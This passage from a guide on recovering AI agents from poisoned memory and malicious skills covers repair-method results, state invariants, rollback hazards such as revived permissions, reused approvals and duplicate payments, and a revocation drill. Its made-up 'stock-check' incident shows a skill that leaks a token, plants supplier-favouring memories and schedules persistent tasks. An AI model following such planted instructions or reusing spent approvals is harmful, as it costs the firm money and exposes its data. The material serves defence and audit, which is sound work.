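| Files | Git history, backups and the log of tool calls | Restore them, and warn anyone who used the bad version |
| Messages | The log of tool calls and the account's sent folder | Send a correction |
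| Purchases | Order numbers in the log and on the supplier's site | Cancel, return or ask for a refund |
| Exposed credentials | Logs of opened files and network requests, and the service's own access log | Cancel them and find out what a stranger did with them |

The agent's software has to record four things as they happen:

- which items the agent read before each action, and which versions
- each tool call, with its details and any reference number it returned
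- each record the agent wrote or changed, and the records it was based on
- the permission that allowed the action.

These logs need to be kept for longer than a bad item is likely to go unnoticed. Claude Code keeps session transcripts for 30 days by default, which would be too short for the Alder Print rule because it lasted more than four months.

The log should list only the notes the agent opened and the skills it activated, not everything Claude Code loads in every session. For text that is always loaded, such as a standing instruction, the firm can repeat the task several times with and without the text, using dummy accounts, and see whether the agent's action changes.

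### How well repair by links works

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested repair on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases in which a faulty memory had led to a wrong answer. The method follows recorded links forward from the faulty memory, keeps anything that also has an independent trusted source, and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. The table compares it with simpler methods and with a version that reruns nearly every step.

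| Repair method | Correct answer after repair | Error returned later | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Follow the links | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Follow the links and rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

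For the "error returned" column, researchers took only the cases that the method had repaired and asked the last question again in a new session, using the repaired memory. Rerunning nearly everything took 24 model calls per case, compared with about 6 for the selective version. The extra calls seem justified for a memory about payments, as long as the rerun uses dummy accounts and doesn't pay anyone twice.

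The researchers identified the faulty memories for every method, so the results don't measure how well the methods can find them. The results also provide little evidence about removing derived memories, because the method kept 141 of the 143 candidates. Each of the 141 had another trusted source, and one such source was enough to keep a record even if it supported only part of it.

### Restoring and compensating

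The owner can restore stored state, such as a memory or a settings file, if an earlier version exists. The owner can only compensate for an email, a payment or a leaked password, because it has already reached somebody else. Some repairs need both. For example, restoring an overwritten price list from Git repairs the file but doesn't correct the quotes that staff sent while it was wrong.

Ding and colleagues describe SagaLLM, which borrows a database method that pairs each step in a long job with a step that compensates for it, such as cancelling an order. The compensating step has to exist beforehand and still be possible when the owner needs it. A supplier, for example, may accept cancellations for only a day. A firm should therefore decide how it would compensate for each kind of outside action before letting an agent take it. If nothing would make up for a mistake, as with publishing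 customers' data, a person should approve the action every time.

### Five rules for stored state

Ding and colleagues think every change to an agent's stored state should obey five rules, or invariants, including authority monotonicity and deletion propagation.

| Invariant | In plain words | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | An item may influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and a permission may shrink but never silently grow | The owner cancels a permission, and restoring an old backup brings it back |
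| Scope non-expansion | An item must not silently spread to other people, tasks or times | The agent merges one employee's note about flying business class into a team summary, then books business class for everyone |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting a record also deletes whatever came from it | The firm deletes a customer's address, but a weekly summary still contains it |
| Provenance preservation | A shortened or merged record keeps enough of its history for someone to check and correct it | "The shop's website says it is our approved supplier" becomes "The shop is our approved supplier" |
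| Rollback traceability | Every action keeps a link to the records that justified it | The firm finds a false price in memory but can't tell which of 200 orders relied on it |

The rules can conflict because a log that nobody can alter is good evidence of where a record came from, but personal data in it can't be deleted on request. The permanent log should therefore hold only random reference numbers, as the firm's proof of erasure does.

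### How much research covers rollback

Ding and colleagues labelled 435 works by the operations they deal with, and a work could have several labels. They found 269 on retrieving stored state, 66 on forgetting it and only 27 on rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

They caution that these are estimates from a selected set of works. Much of their search targeted rollback, deletion and similar topics, so the scarcity probably isn't due to searching for the wrong topics, though they may have missed work that uses other terms. The rollback label was also hard to apply. In a check of 236 works, at least one of two coders applied it to 19, but both applied it to only 11.

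The 27 also combine three different abilities: restoring stored state, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the hardest and rarest. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be less than a third of the number for retrieval. The search ended in June 2026, so it missed the repair tests by Wang and colleagues two months later, which do report success rates and costs.

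### AOEP-v0 and the missing fields

Most memory tests check only an agent's answers. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (pilot version AOEP-v0), which also checks the agent's stored state. In one test, a user sets a billing value, the software restarts and repeats the write, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner asks for deletion. The agent fails if the deleted value remains in a summary, even if its answers are correct.

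The test software delivers these events one at a time, without details that would reveal the expected result. It then asks neutral questions, reconstructs the stored state from the answers and checks the rules itself. It gives one score for carrying out duties, such as recording a deletion or blocking a task whose permission has lapsed, and another for avoiding leaks. A combined score would overrate a system that stores nothing, since it never leaks.

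The pilot tested seven systems in nine situations that together involved 15 duties. A reference program that applied the protocol's rules met all 15, and a system without memory met none. Three systems that kept the full text of events met 7 each, although they searched it in different ways. A store that imitated mem0's method of extracting facts met 4, and mem0 itself met 3.

The text-based systems could usually tell that somebody had deleted a value. They failed at duties that depend on information they had no field for:

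| Missing field | What it records | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission epoch | A counter that rises whenever a permission changes | The agent uses an approval from before the owner cancelled it |
| Deletion ledger | Which records the owner deleted | A repeated write brings a deleted record back |
| Trust tier | How far to trust the source of a record | Text from a web page passes for the owner's instruction |
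| Conflict record | Values that disagree, and who proposed each | The agent picks one without telling anybody |
| Rollback ledger | Which actions somebody has reversed | Nobody can confirm that a bad order was undone |

The result is useful as a list of what to ask a memory vendor, but it is weak evidence about how current agents behave. The models that read the stored text in the main tests had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing information. The study also didn't include a retest of a fact-extracting store with the missing fields added, so it is unclear whether the fields alone would fix the problem or whether extraction loses too much.

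### A bad skill that ran for 20 days

Suppose the made-up firm's office manager installs a skill called `stock-check`, which reorders supplies before they run out. Twenty days later, a colleague notices that the skill always buys from a shop called Northgate, whatever the price.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February (day 0) | The firm backs up the laptop at 02:00; the manager installs the skill at 10:00 |
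| 3 February | The skill's script sends the stock system's access token to an unknown server |
| 4–19 February | The agent saves 14 memories based on the skill, such as "Northgate is our approved supplier" |
| 9 February | The agent schedules a task on the laptop that orders supplies every Monday |
| 10 February | For unrelated reasons, the manager cancels a saved permission to book couriers without asking |
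| 12 February | The agent writes its own skill, `restock`, from the same instructions |
| 16 February | The agent schedules a cloud task that emails stock levels to Northgate every evening |
| 22 February (day 20) | The Monday order goes out, and the firm revokes `stock-check` a few hours later |

The skill left 17 bad items in storage: 14 memories, one derived skill and two scheduled tasks. Over the same 20 days, the agent and its owner made 34 good changes: 26 new memories, 6 corrections to older ones, a skill the manager wrote, and the cancellation of the courier permission.

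| Method | Bad items missed, of 17 | Good changes lost, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the laptop to day 0 | 1 | 34 |
| Delete whatever mentions `stock-check` | 11 | 0 |
| Follow the links and read what they lead to | 1 | 1 |

Restoring the laptop does not affect the cloud task, which runs on Anthropic's servers, and it brings back the courier permission. Searching by name finds only five of the memories and one task.

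The log shows that the agent used the skill in nine sessions and saved 16 memories in them, 11 bad and 5 good. Two later memories link back to those, and so do the derived skill and both tasks. A person reads the 18 memories and deletes the 13 bad ones, along with one good one by mistake. This method misses the last bad memory because it is a summary that the software saved without links.

The firm would do better still to compare the backup with the laptop and list everything that has changed. With the tasks on Anthropic's servers added, the list has 51 changes. At three minutes each, a person could read them all in about two and a half hours and might spot the unlinked summary. If the skill had run for six months, there would be about 460 changes, which would take 23 hours to read, and the reader would need the links to decide what to read first.

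Suppose one of the 14 memories says, "Northgate delivers on Tuesdays and is our approved supplier." The delivery day is true. *memorywire* (2026) describes tests in which no automatic method short of wiping the store could remove bad text mixed into a good record, so a person should split this memory.

Losing good memories can also make an agent less accurate. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tests a repair method that weakens suspicious memories and then restores the ones that seem harmless. One agent's accuracy was 67 percent without the restoring step and 85 percent at the best setting.

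The firm must repair the memories that `restock` uses before it can rebuild the skill without the Northgate rule. Zhao and colleagues follow the same order. By making only the repairs worth their cost, they kept 91 to 94 percent of what a full repair would have saved, for 57 to 76 percent of the cost.

None of these methods touches what has already left the firm:

- **Two orders,** from 15 and 22 February. The firm cancels the second and returns the first, unless the return would cost more than the overcharge.
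- **Six emails** with stock levels. The firm asks Northgate to delete them but can't confirm that it has.
- **One token,** exposed for 19 days. The firm cancels it and reads the stock system's access log from 3 February. If the log is incomplete, the firm should assume that a stranger read everything the token could open.

### How a rollback can bring back revoked items

Restoring a backup can bring back any item revoked after the backup was made. The firm should keep its tombstones and list of revocations outside the backup, and reapply them before the restored agent starts.

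Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back approvals it has already used. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just after it had received a single-use approval. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) includes the single use of approvals in a formal contract for software that pauses and resumes agents.

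A restored agent may also repeat a payment it no longer remembers. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and got a duplicate payment in all ten trials where they restored the agent, and in none of the ten where they didn't. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number. The researchers propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions. If the agent tried the same action again, it would get the recorded result, and a changed request would need a deliberate decision. They haven't built this yet, and it would rely on a model to judge whether two requests are the same.

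Partial restores can also make an agent's records wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If somebody then restores the old files but keeps the agent's current records, the agent may release the malware as verified. Some products restore only the agent's conversation and progress, others restore project files, and a few restore a whole virtual machine, but none of them undoes the agent's effects on the outside world.

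A safer rollback would go in this order:

1. Stop the agent and pause its scheduled tasks, including those in the cloud.
2. Restore the backup on a machine that can't reach any accounts.
3. Apply every revocation made since the date of the backup.
4. Cancel the approvals and credentials in the backup, and issue new ones where the agent still needs them.
5. Compare the agent's unfinished tasks with the log of outside actions, and mark those it has already done.
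6. Repeat any scans or tests whose results the agent relies on, then reconnect it.

The firm should also shut down the old copy before reconnecting the restored one, or two agents could use the same permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats this as a question of dividing authority among an agent's earlier, current and restored versions.

### A revocation drill

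A firm can test whether all this works by planting a harmless item and revoking it. The item could be a skill that tells the agent to end each stock report with the phrase "harbour lantern", list products in reverse alphabetical order, and remember both as preferences. After the skill is revoked, a script can search for the phrase. If new reports still list products in reverse order once every mention of the skill has gone, the agent is still following it.

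The organiser installs the skill on ten machines, with their users' agreement, and leaves it there for two weeks so the agents can save memories and summaries. The organiser keeps a private list of every copy, checked by hand. Ten similar agents never receive the skill and are used for comparison, because an agent might occasionally choose reverse order without it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes After-DeleteBench, a test that uses the same kind of comparison.

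At 10:00 on the day of the drill, the organiser reports the skill as malicious to whoever normally handles revocations. One of the ten laptops is switched off. The others produce a stock report every 15 minutes, so that the organiser can see when each agent stops following the skill. The results might look like this:

| Measure | How to count it | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the report until the last agent stops following the skill | 2 hours 15 minutes for nine machines; the tenth still open |
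| Share of copies reached | Installed copies disabled by the end of the day | 9 of 10 |
| Surviving derived copies | Memories, summaries and skills made from it that an agent can still use | 8 of 40 |
| Reappearances | Removed copies that return within 30 days | 2 of 41 |
| Good items lost | Unrelated items that the clean-up deleted | 8 of 400 |

The last measure is there because wiping every agent's memory would otherwise look like a perfect result. *memorywire* uses a score that combines all of these except speed:

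recovery = harmonic mean of (share of bad items removed, share of good items kept) × resistance to reappearance

Here the firm removed 41 of 50 bad items (0.82) and kept 392 of 400 good ones (0.98), for a harmonic mean of about 0.89. If resistance means the share of removed items that did not return, it is 39/41, or about 0.95, and the score is about 0.85. Doing nothing and wiping everything would both score zero.

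The single score makes it easy to compare drills, but it counts all items equally, and one surviving permission to make payments matters more than ten surviving preferences. The firm should therefore find out which step missed each surviving item.

During the 30 days, the organiser should also restore one machine from a backup made while the skill was installed, because an ordinary month may not include a rollback. When the machine that was off returns, the organiser should check it that day. At the end, the organiser uses the private list to remove whatever is left.
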